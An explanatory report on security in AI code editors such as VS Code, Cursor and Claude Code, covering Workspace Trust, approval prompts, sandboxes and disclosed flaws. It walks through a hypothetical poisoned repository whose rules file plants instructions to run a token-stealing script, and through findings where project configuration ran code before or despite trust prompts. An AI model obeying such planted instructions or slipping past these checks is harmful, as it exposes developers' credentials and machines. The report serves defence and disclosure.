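# Disabled safeguards and poisoned rules files in AI code editors

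## What can an AI code editor do, and what is meant to restrain it?

An AI code editor is a program for writing software. Its built-in agent, a language model connected to tools, can edit files and run commands. Widely used examples are Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, used with the GitHub Copilot assistant; Cursor, a commercial editor built on VS Code; and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs in a terminal or inside an editor. Developers use these programs on repositories, which are folders of source code and its change history, and many repositories come from strangers.

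Opening a stranger's project carried some risk even before agents existed, because a project can include configuration that makes the editor run a program. With agents, a project can also include plain text that the model treats as instructions and can act on. The editors have safeguards against both risks, but some are off by default, including Cursor's version of the main one, and developers turn off others because they interrupt the work.

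### From autocomplete to agents

The first AI coding assistants completed lines of code. The developer pressed a key to accept a suggestion or kept typing to ignore it, and no code ran until the developer ran it.

An agent works in a loop. The developer types a request, such as "add a login page", and the editor sends it to the model along with material about the project and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs, for example to read a file or run a command. The editor, an ordinary program, carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model does not access the disk directly, which is why the restraints are in the editor or the operating system beneath it.

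*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of attacks on Copilot and Cursor, reports that Copilot had over 15 million developers by early 2025 and that Cursor gained over one million users in less than two years. Agents have since displaced older ways of working. In its release notes *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), dated June 24, Microsoft deprecated the editor's separate Edit mode and recommended Agent mode instead.

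A command that the editor starts normally runs under the developer's own user account. Desktop operating systems grant most file permissions to accounts and draw few distinctions between the programs an account runs, so the command can read nearly everything the developer can. On a working machine, that includes the source code of other projects, the SSH keys in the home directory (files used to log in to servers without a password) and the access tokens that cloud providers' command-line tools leave on disk. The command can also change the file that the shell runs whenever a terminal opens, which lets it keep acting after the editor closes. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021), a post on the VS Code blog, adds that attackers want such machines because stolen tokens and the software the developer later publishes can spread an attack to other people.

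### Workspace Trust: one question per folder

Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust in 2021, with version 1.57 of VS Code, before coding agents were in common use. It was needed, Dias explained, because an editor runs code from a project in places where the user may not expect it. For example, a build task can start before a debugging session, and the editor can load a linter, which checks code for errors, from the project's folder instead of using the copy installed on the machine. These features work as designed, and Microsoft had been covering them one at a time with separate permission prompts. Dias called this a losing game of whack-a-mole, in which users met several slightly different questions and none of them settled whether to trust the whole folder. He added that nobody had yet attacked users through VS Code in this way.

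Workspace Trust replaced them with a single question about whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in a folder. The question is about who wrote the files because the editor cannot tell whether code is malicious, but the user may know where it came from.

The team first tried opening folders in a limited state, with a small notification that let users lift the limits. In testing, people overlooked the notification, and some spent the session troubleshooting an editor they thought they had broken. Microsoft therefore chose a dialog that blocked the window when a new folder opened. Five years later, it returned to a design similar to the first. Since version 1.126 (June 2026), a new folder opens in Restricted Mode under a banner, and the dialog appears at opening only for users who turn it back on.

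A folder that the user has not trusted opens in Restricted Mode. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* documentation, agents, tasks and debugging do not run in this mode. The editor will not open a terminal until the user trusts the folder, because a shell can run files from the folder as it starts. The editor also ignores project settings that could name a program to run, and disables extensions whose authors have not declared support for the mode. The user can still read and edit code.

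Restricted Mode's protections apply before anything in the folder has run, and they end when the user grants trust. Trust applies to the folder, so it also covers files added by later updates. A user who trusts a parent folder trusts every project inside it. Microsoft also warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode.

Cursor inherits the feature but still shipped with it off in 2026, according to its *Agent Security*. Claude Code has a comparable trust dialog, which Anthropic says appears when a developer starts an interactive session in a folder they have not yet trusted.

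### Approval prompts, allowlists and auto-run

An approval prompt appears later, when the agent is about to take a single action, and shows the developer the command or edit. The editors require approval for different actions. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent reads project files freely but asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Cursor lets the agent change ordinary project files without asking and saves the changes to disk at once, but asks before changes to configuration files.

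The prompt controls whether a command starts, not what it does afterwards. Anthropic notes that once the user has approved a shell command, the command can write anywhere the user's account can.

A developer can use a command allowlist to approve some commands in advance. The tool compares the text of each proposed command with the list and runs those that match without asking. But the text of a command can be a poor guide to its effect. For example, a developer who allows `npm test`, the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests, has allowed whatever the project's authors wrote into the test script.

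Auto-run is any mode in which the agent runs commands without an approval prompt for each one. In its simplest form, no other check replaces the prompt. This form is called "Run Everything" in Cursor and `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated containers and virtual machines. GitHub (2026) announced with the February release of VS Code that a developer could turn on global approval by typing `/yolo` into the chat.

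In other forms of auto-run, a classifier, which is a second model, reviews proposed actions in place of the developer. Cursor made such a mode, Auto-review, its recommended default on May 29, 2026, according to the changelog in its *Run Modes* page. Allowlisted calls run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox when possible, and the classifier reviews the rest. Cursor's *Agent Security* page lists a stricter default, approval for terminal commands, but the dated changelog is the better guide. By October 2026, Claude Code also started interactive sessions in a classifier-reviewed mode, at least on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Cursor warns that its classifier can allow a call the developer would have blocked.

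### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts a command while it runs. The operating system limits which files the process and any program it starts can read or write, and which network addresses they can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* contrasts this with permission rules, which Claude Code applies to the text of the command before it runs. The sandbox's limits still apply when an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

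Both halves of the limit matter. Anthropic gives the example of SSH keys, which a compromised agent could send out if the sandbox restricted files but left the network open. The defaults therefore deserve a close look, and as of October 2026 they differed a good deal:

- Claude Code's sandbox let commands write only inside the working directory and made them ask before contacting a new domain. It let them read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials.
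- Cursor's default also let the agent read outside the project without asking. A stricter option arrived on October 1. Sandboxed commands could reach a built-in list of package registries and similar hosts.
- Copilot's sandbox allowed outbound network access by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*.

Claude Code's command sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic advises developers who also want to confine its built-in file tools, hooks and MCP servers to run the entire program inside an outer sandbox or container. A hook is a command that a coding tool runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. An MCP server is a helper program that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs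 commands without the sandbox.

### Configuration and rules files

Two kinds of files in a repository matter here. One is configuration, which the editor parses and carries out. The simplest example is a task, a command that the project defines in a file called `tasks.json`. A setting in that file can make the task run as soon as someone opens the folder, which makes it an automatic task. The trade publication Techzine describes this as intended behaviour and notes that VS Code requires the user to grant trust first. Cursor inherits the same task system, as a reply in the Cursor forum thread *runOn folderOpen tasks are not executed on startup* confirms, though the thread is about a bug that kept automatic tasks from running when the editor started.

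Rules files act through the model, giving it standing instructions in ordinary language, such as which test framework to use, how long a line may be and how to build the project. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, a post from the Cooperative Computing Lab, a university research group, credits them with more consistent code and less repetition in requests, and they have spread because they are useful in this way. The formats have also converged, so one file can reach the users of several products. VS Code began to load `AGENTS.md` automatically with the release described in Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Anthropic says Claude Code can read the same file in place of its own `CLAUDE.md`. Cortex Code Desktop, a coding tool from the data company Snowflake, recognises all the common file names, according to Snowflake's *Instruction files*.

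| File in the repository | Tools that read it | What acts on it | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code, Cursor | Editor | Runs a command, if so marked when the folder opens |
| `.vscode/settings.json` | VS Code, Cursor | Editor and extensions | Changes which program the editor calls, for example as a linter |
| `.vscode/mcp.json` | VS Code | Editor | Starts an MCP server |
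| `.mcp.json` | VS Code, Claude Code | Editor | Starts an MCP server |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | Editor | Defines hooks; sets permission rules and sandbox paths |
| `.cursor/sandbox.json` | Cursor | Editor | Changes what sandboxed commands can reach |
| `.cursor/permissions.json` | Cursor | Classifier | Tilts Auto-review towards allowing or blocking an action |
| `AGENTS.md` | VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code, Cortex Code | Model | Steers the agent from the start of a session |
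| `CLAUDE.md` | Claude Code, Cortex Code | Model | The same |
| `.cursor/rules/` | Cursor, Cortex Code | Model | The same |
| README, source code, any other text | Any agent that opens it | Model | Can steer the agent once it has read the file |

The division is not perfectly clean. Cursor's `permissions.json` looks like configuration, but it holds sentences in plain English, and a model interprets them.

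### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In a prompt injection, a model finds instructions in material it is reading and follows them as if its user had written them. Anthropic's mild example is a README with unusual instructions that Claude Code might incorporate into its actions in ways the operator did not expect. Liu and colleagues attribute this weakness to models' tendency to confuse user data with system instructions.

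That tendency arises because a language model receives the editor's instructions, the developer's request, the rules file and the contents of every opened file as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train the model to give some parts more weight. But this weighting is learned, and nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in a README from shaping the next output just as a sentence from the user would. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into form fields. Programmers could fix it by passing the query and the data separately, so that the database never interpreted the data as a command. A language model has no such second channel. A strict separation would not always be welcome either, since a developer who asks an agent to follow the setup steps in a README wants it to take instructions from a file.

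With rules files the confusion hardly needs explaining, because the editor presents them to the model as instructions. Cursor's *Rules* describes them as "system-level instructions" that go at the start of the model's context. A poisoned rules file, one into which an attacker has written instructions, therefore arrives with more standing than a stray comment in the source code. (The attacker can also write in characters that the screen does not show.)

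A defender can add a line to `AGENTS.md` that forbids the agent to read credentials, and that line may well influence the agent. But according to Microsoft's guidance, "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary."

### One repository, two routes

The threat model assumes an attacker with limited power, who controls some of the content that ends up in the repository but has no access to the developer's machine. They might publish a project, get a change accepted into someone else's, or offer a rules file for others to copy. Developers do copy such files. `awesome-cursorrules`, the public collection from which Liu and colleagues took their test files, had over 33,100 stars on GitHub. The researchers count an attack as successful when the agent runs the attacker's command while doing the user's task, and as failed when the agent ignores or refuses the command. They also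 assume that the developer has turned on auto-run, which they consider common practice, but note that some attacks work without it.

Suppose a developer who needs bar charts finds a small, working library called `quickbars`. An attacker has added an automatic task to the repository's `.vscode/tasks.json`, with a dull name like "prepare environment". The attacker has also added an instruction to `AGENTS.md`, among sensible advice on formatting, to run the project's diagnostic script before any other work. Both the task and the script look for cloud tokens in the home directory and send them to the attacker's server.

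The first route begins when the developer opens the folder in an editor with Workspace Trust off, or grants trust out of habit. The editor reads `tasks.json`, finds a task marked to run on opening, and starts it under the developer's account. Restricted Mode would have stopped the task from running. The theft requires no request from the developer and no AI model, so it would work even on a machine where nobody had ever signed in to an AI service. Approval prompts do not prevent it because they cover only the agent's actions, and the sandbox for the agent's commands does not confine a task that the editor itself launches.

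Suppose the developer noticed the task, deleted it, and then trusted the folder. They ask the agent for a chart with two colours. The editor places `AGENTS.md` at the start of the model's context, and the model treats the diagnostic script as part of the job and proposes a command to run it. Workspace Trust offers no further protection, because the developer has already trusted the folder. If approval prompts are on, the developer sees a request to run a script with a harmless name and would have to open the script to learn more. With bare auto-run, the script starts without approval. A sandbox that blocks unknown hosts would still block the upload, unless the developer approves a second attempt outside it.

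## What can a repository run when Workspace Trust is off?

When Workspace Trust is off, an editor built on VS Code treats every folder as trusted. The repository's configuration can then start programs under the developer's account. A task can run as soon as the folder opens, and a project setting can name a program that the editor starts when the developer views a certain type of file. Cursor has shipped with the feature off since at least November 2023, and its documentation still listed that default in September 2026.

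### From a file to a running command

Take the `quickbars` library again, with its task called "prepare environment". Cloning the repository only copies files to the disk. The task arrives with the rest because, as Microsoft points out, task definitions are part of the source code that everyone who clones a project receives. Then the developer opens the folder:

1. The editor reads `.vscode/tasks.json`, which lists the project's tasks. Each task has a name, a command and some options.
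2. The editor checks whether the user has trusted the folder. With Workspace Trust off, every folder passes.
3. The editor looks for tasks whose `runOn` option has the value `folderOpen`. Any other task waits until the developer starts it. A user setting, `task.allowAutomaticTasks`, can keep automatic tasks from starting at all.
4. The editor opens a terminal in its own window, starts a shell there and gives it the task's command.
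5. The shell runs the command as the developer, normally with the project folder as its working directory.

The option has ordinary uses, such as starting a compiler that rebuilds the project after every change. The same file can hold separate commands for Windows, macOS and Linux. It can also keep the terminal panel from coming to the front, so the developer may not notice that anything ran.

The command has only the developer's own privileges, but these can be enough to reach beyond the laptop. Oasis Security (2025) argues in *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* that an attacker can move on to the systems that build and deploy an employer's software, where automated accounts often have broad permissions. It describes this as a likely consequence but cites no attack that has done so.

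### The same folder in two editors

Suppose `quickbars` also contains a project setting that names a program. A developer opens the folder for the first time in VS Code and then in Cursor, using each editor's default settings.

| | VS Code (since June 2026) | Cursor (September 2026, except where dated) |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace Trust | On | Off |
| The new folder | Opens in Restricted Mode under a banner | Opens with everything enabled |
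| Task marked to run on opening | Does not start, even after the user grants trust | Started without a question, as Oasis Security reported in September 2025 |
| Project setting that names a program | Has no effect until the user grants trust | Takes effect at once |
| AI agent | Off until the user grants trust | Available at once |

In Restricted Mode, VS Code prompts users to trust a folder before it lists the folder's tasks. Users can turn Workspace Trust off, and Microsoft notes that the editor then behaves as it did before version 1.57. Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default, so its users are roughly where VS Code users were before Microsoft introduced the feature in 2021.

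The entry for Cursor's automatic tasks has an older date because Cursor's current default is unclear. Microsoft changed the default of `task.allowAutomaticTasks` in February 2026, and Cursor, which builds on VS Code, may have adopted that change in a later version. Cursor's *Agent Security* page does not mention the setting. Oasis still described the tasks as running when it updated its report on May 1, 2026, but it did not name a version it had retested. Cursor users who want to be certain can set the value to `off`, as Oasis also suggests.

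### What researchers reported, and when

The first known report of the problem was a GitHub issue in November 2023. According to *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, which the security company Imperva published in September 2024, a maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default in Cursor and that users could turn it on with one line in their settings.

Imperva found the problem independently and demonstrated it with a different mechanism from the automatic task. VS Code can check PHP files for errors by running the PHP program on the user's machine, and the setting `php.validate.executablePath` gives that program's path. A repository can set this path in `.vscode/settings.json`, and Imperva set it to a script inside the repository. When the developer viewed a PHP file, the editor ran the script instead of PHP.

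An automatic task only needs the developer to open the folder, but this attack also needs them to open a PHP file. A repository's author can make that likely by writing the project in PHP. Imperva's script worked on macOS and Linux, and the company expected it to work on Windows with small changes.

Microsoft's documentation uses the same setting to illustrate the purpose of Restricted Mode. VS Code's PHP extension accepts a project's value for the setting only in a trusted folder, because the value could name a malicious program. Imperva had therefore found a known danger that VS Code could already block, but Cursor shipped with that protection turned off. Imperva wrote to Cursor to make sure the company understood the consequences and had received no reply when it published.

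On September 10, 2025, Oasis reported the automatic task, the simplest version so far because the developer only had to open the folder. The trade press brought the finding to a wider audience. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025), for example, compared Cursor's default with VS Code's. Cursor told Oasis that users could enable Workspace Trust themselves and that it would soon publish updated security guidance.

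There is little to dispute about the technical facts. Imperva and Oasis each showed code running, Microsoft describes both mechanisms as the reason Workspace Trust exists, and Cursor documents that the feature is off by default. Much less is known about exposure. Neither Imperva nor Oasis measured how many Cursor users had turned Workspace Trust on, or how often users opened strangers' repositories.

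Hooks in a project's configuration can also start commands, as tasks and program paths can. According to *CVE-2026-48124*, an entry in Debian's vulnerability tracker, Cursor could run hooks from a project's `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in Claude Code's format, without asking for separate approval until this was fixed in version 3.0.0. The hooks ran when the agent finished a turn, so the developer had to use the agent first.

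### Why Cursor leaves the feature off

In October 2025, Cursor explained that Restricted Mode "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for". It recommended opening untrusted repositories in other tools, such as a basic text editor. By May 2026, its explanation mentioned only AI features, but the advice was unchanged. Cursor gave the same reason and advice in September, with the same default.

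Some secondary accounts state that Cursor has since reversed the default, but its own documentation contradicts them for all three of those dates. In July 2026, the company still presented Workspace Trust as something for customers to switch on when it answered a report that Cursor on Windows would run a file named `git.exe` from a project folder, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026).

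The reason is accurate, but VS Code also turns its agents off in an untrusted folder, and Microsoft accepts that loss by keeping Workspace Trust on by default. The loss probably matters more to Cursor. People choose Cursor for its AI features, and a new user who finds them missing in a first project may conclude that the product does not work. Some of the people who tested Microsoft's first design made a similar mistake.

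However, Restricted Mode only affects folders that the user has not trusted. With Workspace Trust on, developers opening their own projects would have to answer a question or click a banner, after which the AI features work as before. For these projects, Cursor's default avoids only that interruption, and the explanation about broken features does not apply.

Cursor's command-line agent already asks users whether they trust each new repository. In a thread on the company's forum, *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user complains about these prompts and asks for a way to trust a whole directory tree in advance. The reply confirms that the existing option to skip the prompt works only when the agent runs without an interactive session. Cursor's desktop editor can open the same repositories, but it doesn't ask about trust by default. The complaint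 comes from a single user, but it shows the irritation that the desktop default avoids.

Following the advice to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor would prevent tasks from starting, because such an editor has no task system. But developers have to decide that a repository is untrusted before opening it, and with Workspace Trust off, Cursor does not prompt them to make that decision. Someone who clones a library to evaluate it may not think of it as untrusted. A Cursor user who turned Workspace Trust on could read the code in Restricted Mode and would not need a second program.

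### How other editors chose

Since Oasis published its report, Microsoft has changed the default for `task.allowAutomaticTasks` in VS Code from `on` to `off`, according to the release notes *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), dated February 4. Microsoft says it made the change to prevent unintended execution. Users can restore the old behaviour in their settings.

This matters most after the user has granted trust. Until February, trusting a folder was enough to let its automatic tasks run, so a developer who trusted `quickbars` to use the agent would also have started its "prepare environment" task. Trusting a folder and allowing its automatic tasks are now separate decisions, but settings that name a program still take effect as soon as the user trusts the folder.

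An update to the same release, version 1.109, introduced hooks, a preview feature that gives repositories a new way to supply commands. VS Code can read hooks from a project's `.claude/settings.json`, so a team can share one set between VS Code and Claude Code. Workspace Trust should also block these hooks, since agents do not run in an untrusted folder, but the setting for automatic tasks does not cover them.

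Zed, another code editor with built-in AI features, went from no trust check to Restricted Mode by default in December 2025. Swanson (2025), in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, attributes the change to two vulnerability reports from Aaron Portnoy of the security firm Mindgard. Both concerned commands in a project's `.zed/settings.json`:

- The file could define an MCP server, and Zed ran the command for it when the developer opened the project.
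- The file could replace the command for a language server, the helper program that supplies an editor with error messages and completions for one programming language. Zed ran the replacement when the developer opened a file in that language.

The language-server flaw closely resembles the one Imperva demonstrated in Cursor, with a project setting that decides which program the editor calls for a given type of file. Zed responded by changing the default. Swanson argues that the manufacturer should carry the first burden of security, because developers are busy and many will go without protection if they have to find it in a hardening guide. He concedes that the extra step will feel like friction to some users. Zed therefore included a setting that trusts every project automatically, for people who work in a disposable virtual machine or only on their own code, but advised most users against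 it.

Zed now also blocks a project's tasks and debugging configurations, including tasks in VS Code's `.vscode/tasks.json`, until the user trusts the project. It saves a user's decision to stay in Restricted Mode, so the dialog does not reappear at every restart.

Theia IDE, an open-source editor, asks about trust the first time a user opens a folder and treats closing the dialog as a refusal. The command-line agents Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI also showed a folder-trust prompt in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor's desktop default was therefore unusual among these tools by 2026.

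### Could an editor offer AI help without trusting the folder?

In its explanation, Cursor assumes that developers must choose between AI features and Restricted Mode. That choice is awkward because a model could help a developer examine a stranger's repository. Someone who has just cloned `quickbars` might want to ask what the project does, and whether anything in it looks suspicious, before deciding to trust it.

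To help at that point, an editor has to keep the project's configuration from running commands. It also has to deal with prompt injection, which is the reason Microsoft gives for turning agents off.

The configuration is the easier part to handle, because the editor can ignore it. According to IBM's *Workspace trust*, the company's coding assistant, Bob, still works in an untrusted project but runs in "restricted safe mode". It does not load the project's settings or connect to the project's MCP servers, and only Bob's built-in modes are available. Zed similarly starts tools that the user installed globally, including Copilot, whether or not the user has trusted the project.

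Editors need to decide separately how to treat rules files in untrusted folders. Zed does not list them among the things that its Restricted Mode blocks. In Snowflake's Cortex Code Desktop, an untrusted folder's `AGENTS.md` has no effect because a request for trust replaces the whole chat. Hooks and MCP servers stay off as well. An editor could instead keep the chat open but leave `AGENTS.md` out of the instructions at the start of the model's context, so that the file loses its special standing. This would not end prompt injection, because the model could still read the file if the developer asked about it, and a comment in the source code could contain the same instruction.

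The remaining protection has to come from limiting what a misled model can do. An agent that can read files only inside `quickbars`, and cannot use a terminal or write files, cannot reach the developer's cloud tokens, whatever the repository's text leads it to attempt. It has no secrets to leak, because everything it can read came from the stranger. This protection fails if the agent can also read the home directory and fetch web pages, because it can send stolen data to a server by including it in a web address. Since version 1.109, VS Code has let an agent read outside the project with the user's permission, and a mode for untrusted folders would have to withhold that ability.

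In its guidance for extension authors, Microsoft asks whether an extension relies on files in the open folder. An extension that never uses the folder's contents probably does not need the folder to be trusted. An AI assistant that explains the code does use those contents, but an assistant limited to that task could read the files without running them.

Even such an assistant could give a wrong answer. Whoever wrote `quickbars` might plant text that leads the model to describe the project as safe, and the developer might then trust the folder. An editor could warn about this, but a warning offers little protection when the model's explanation sounds confident.

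IBM chose a more permissive design. Bob can still use tools in an untrusted folder, but it asks for approval before each use, even if the user has turned on auto-approval everywhere else. This makes it more useful than an assistant that can only read, but a single approval can let the project's code run. To guarantee that nothing from the folder runs, an editor would have to refuse such commands instead of asking about them.

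If the agent can edit files, the project's configuration becomes a danger again. Docker's *Workspace trust* describes agents that run in a sandbox but share the project folder with the developer's machine. Such an agent can change `.vscode/tasks.json` or the scripts that Git runs at certain moments, and the developer's own editor or Git may later run those changes outside the sandbox. Docker advises developers to review them as they would a contribution from a stranger. The Hacker News reported that Amazon had to fix a flaw of this type in its editor Kiro, where an agent could write a poisoned `tasks.json` that then ran when the folder opened. A safer assistant for untrusted folders would write its edits to disk only after the developer accepted them.

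None of these pieces is unusual, and IBM and Zed already ship some of them. This suggests that Cursor could offer at least explanation and search in an untrusted folder if it separated those features from the ones that run commands. Unlike a full agent, this limited version could not build the project or run its tests to check its own suggestions. A developer who wanted that would still have to grant trust.

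Another compromise is to run the project's code in a container, a separate system with few of the developer's files. Microsoft supports agent sessions in Dev Containers, its format for describing such an environment. As of *Visual Studio Code 1.149*, however, these sessions automatically receive the developer's Git credentials and access to the SSH keys held by the machine's key agent, so that the AI agent can push code without signing in again. Code from a malicious repository could try to use the same access. Sessions that also have terminal sandboxing receive only the developer's Git user name and email address, so they are the better choice for a repository like `quickbars`.

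## Do trust prompts protect the developers who see them?

A trust prompt protects a developer only if the tool waits for an answer before running code, the developer can tell what agreeing would allow, and declining is a realistic choice. Security researchers have found problems with all three. Vendors have usually fixed flaws that let code run before the prompt appeared. They have been less willing to act when code runs after the developer agrees, and Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a folder has accepted whatever its configuration does. It is harder to establish whether developers ever decline, because the researcher who claims that everyone clicks "Trust" offers no measurements.

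### Code that runs before the answer

Claude Code reads a project's settings from `.claude/settings.json`. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, describes two ways that file took effect too early.

One involved MCP servers, which a project can define in `.mcp.json`. Claude Code normally asked before starting them, but either of two options in the project's settings, `enableAllProjectMcpServers` or `enabledMcpjsonServers`, could approve them in advance. These options save a team from setting up the same tools on every machine, but a stranger's repository could include them too. When the researchers started Claude Code in a test folder, the calculator, their harmless stand-in for an attack, opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it.

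The other flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. The project's settings could change the address where Claude Code sent requests meant for Anthropic. Claude Code contacted that address as it started, before the user had answered the dialog, and included the key in every request. An attacker who put their own server's address in the settings would have received the key. With it, Donenfeld and Vanunu could read, add and delete files that the victim's colleagues had stored in a shared area of Anthropic's API service.

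In both cases, Claude Code acted on the repository's settings before the user had decided whether to trust the repository. Anthropic fixed both flaws by making the program wait for that decision. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, lists a related flaw from March 2026, CVE-2026-33068, in which a project setting made Claude Code skip the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed that flaw too.

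Cursor's command-line agent had a similar problem. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the agent started an MCP server without warning from a cloned project's `.cursor/mcp.json` as soon as the developer opened the project. Cursor fixed this in September 2025.

In 2026, the security company Manifold found that a newer feature of the same agent behaved similarly. The feature creates a worktree, a second working copy of the repository, so the agent can make changes without touching the files the developer is editing. A new worktree has no build output, so Cursor ran setup commands from a configuration file in the repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that these commands ran before the developer saw a trust prompt. They also ran outside the sandbox,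 even if the developer had turned it on.

Manifold reported the flaw on July 20, 2026, and three days later Cursor released a build that made the setup commands wait for an answer to the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. According to Manifold, Cursor said that the victim has to clone or open an attacker's repository, and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold answered that cloning repositories is what the product is for, and that the 2025 flaw had also depended on it. INCIBE lists that flaw with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Cursor's second point is hard to reconcile with its fix, which added the wait for the trust prompt.

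| Finding | What happened before the user could answer | Fixed | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | The repository's MCP server started | September 22, 2025 | October 3, 2025 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code sent the API key to an address from the repository | December 28, 2025 | January 21, 2026 |
| Cursor's command-line agent, CVE-2025-64109 | The repository's MCP server started | September 2025 | November 5, 2025 |
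| Cursor's command-line agent, worktree setup | The repository's setup commands ran | July 23, 2026 | None from Cursor; Manifold published on August 10, 2026 |

A developer cannot avoid this kind of failure by answering the trust prompt carefully, because the damage is done before they answer. The only remedy is to update, but the worktree flaw has no advisory, so people running an older build may not know they need a newer one. Updating also fixes only part of the problem. Manifold said that the setup commands still ran outside the sandbox in builds available when it published.

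In the Cursor forum thread *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, a user of the desktop editor reports as a bug that these setup commands no longer run without approval. A reply in a related thread, *New /worktree waits for approval due to sandbox*, says the company was working on removing the prompts that appear when a worktree is created. A team that removes a prompt because it annoys users has to check that another prompt still appears before the repository's code runs.

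### What a yes allows

In July 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported their earliest finding, about a hook that ran at the start of a Claude Code session. The trust dialog mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Because the tool asks before it runs an ordinary shell command, the researchers expected it to ask before running the hook too. Instead, the hook ran as soon as they accepted the dialog.

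Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning in the dialog, and it published a security advisory. The fix changed what users read before accepting, which suggests that Anthropic then considered the dialog's wording a security matter.

According to Adversa AI, Claude Code's trust dialog before version 2.1 included a warning that `.mcp.json` could execute code, and users could choose to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. The dialog that replaced it reads, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?", followed by a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. It no longer mentions MCP servers or includes the option to disable them.

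Suppose the `quickbars` repository defines an MCP server called "linter" and includes a settings file that approves it. The developer starts Claude Code in the folder and presses Enter because "Yes, I trust this folder" is already highlighted. The server then runs as an ordinary program under the developer's account, so it can steal the cloud tokens in the home directory before the developer types a request, without involving the model.

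Anthropic states in its documentation that servers in a project's `.mcp.json` have their own approval prompt. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, that prompt did not appear if the repository approved the servers in advance, using the same two settings that Check Point had used. Anthropic's earlier fix had made the servers wait until the user accepted the trust dialog, but after that the repository could still approve its own servers.

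Adversa AI then tried the attack on three other command-line agents. One keypress was enough in all of them, but the dialogs differed in what they told the developer. In May 2026 they compared as follows:

| Tool | Mentions MCP servers | Lists each server | Highlighted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
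| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI's trust prompt gives a careful reader the most information, although the reader can tell little about a command from a name like "linter". Adversa AI's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code behaved the same way after a different approval message.

Claude Code gives a stronger warning about another risky setting. If a project's settings request `bypassPermissions`, the mode without approval prompts, Claude Code shows a separate dialog in red text after the trust dialog, with "No, exit" highlighted. Adversa AI thinks the extra protection is on the less dangerous setting. `bypassPermissions` lets the agent use its own tools freely, but nothing happens until the model calls one. An MCP server can be any program, and it starts immediately. Anthropic replied that the settings operate on different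 surfaces, and that an additional safeguard on one does not mean the other lacks a boundary.

Anthropic declined the entire TrustFall report. In its threat model, the trust dialog is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and a user who accepts it has consented to everything in `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`. CVE-2025-59536 crossed that boundary because its code ran before the dialog, but TrustFall's code runs afterwards, so by Anthropic's reasoning the boundary is working as designed.

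Adversa AI objects that users cannot tell what they are agreeing to, though it does not dispute the boundary Anthropic has set. It argues that a reasonable person takes "trust this folder" to mean the code in the folder, and would not expect a program to start and read SSH keys elsewhere on the disk. This is a good objection to the present wording, which mentions only files "here". Anthropic can define consent as it likes in a threat model, but users who do not understand the question have not made a decision by answering yes.

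Better wording would help, but a prompt that listed only the obvious dangers would be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what a trusted repository could run before the developer's first request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the developer to review each hook separately but started the project's MCP servers without a separate review. In Claude Code, the researchers ran a program from the repository without using hooks or MCP servers. They used a project setting to change where the tool looked for Git, so its routine startup checks ran their program instead.

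*Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) describes another problem with Git checks. An attack that Manifold calls GitSpawn exploits the checks that command-line agents make as they start. It works only if the repository reaches the developer as copied files, because an ordinary clone does not carry the attack.

Datadog concludes that manual review cannot prove a repository is safe, and advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. This suggests a simpler warning than a full inventory. One sentence saying that the folder may start programs with access to the user's whole account would cover hooks, MCP servers and the altered path to Git. It would not help developers judge whether `quickbars` is malicious, but it would show them what they risk if they judge wrongly.

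### When nobody is there to answer

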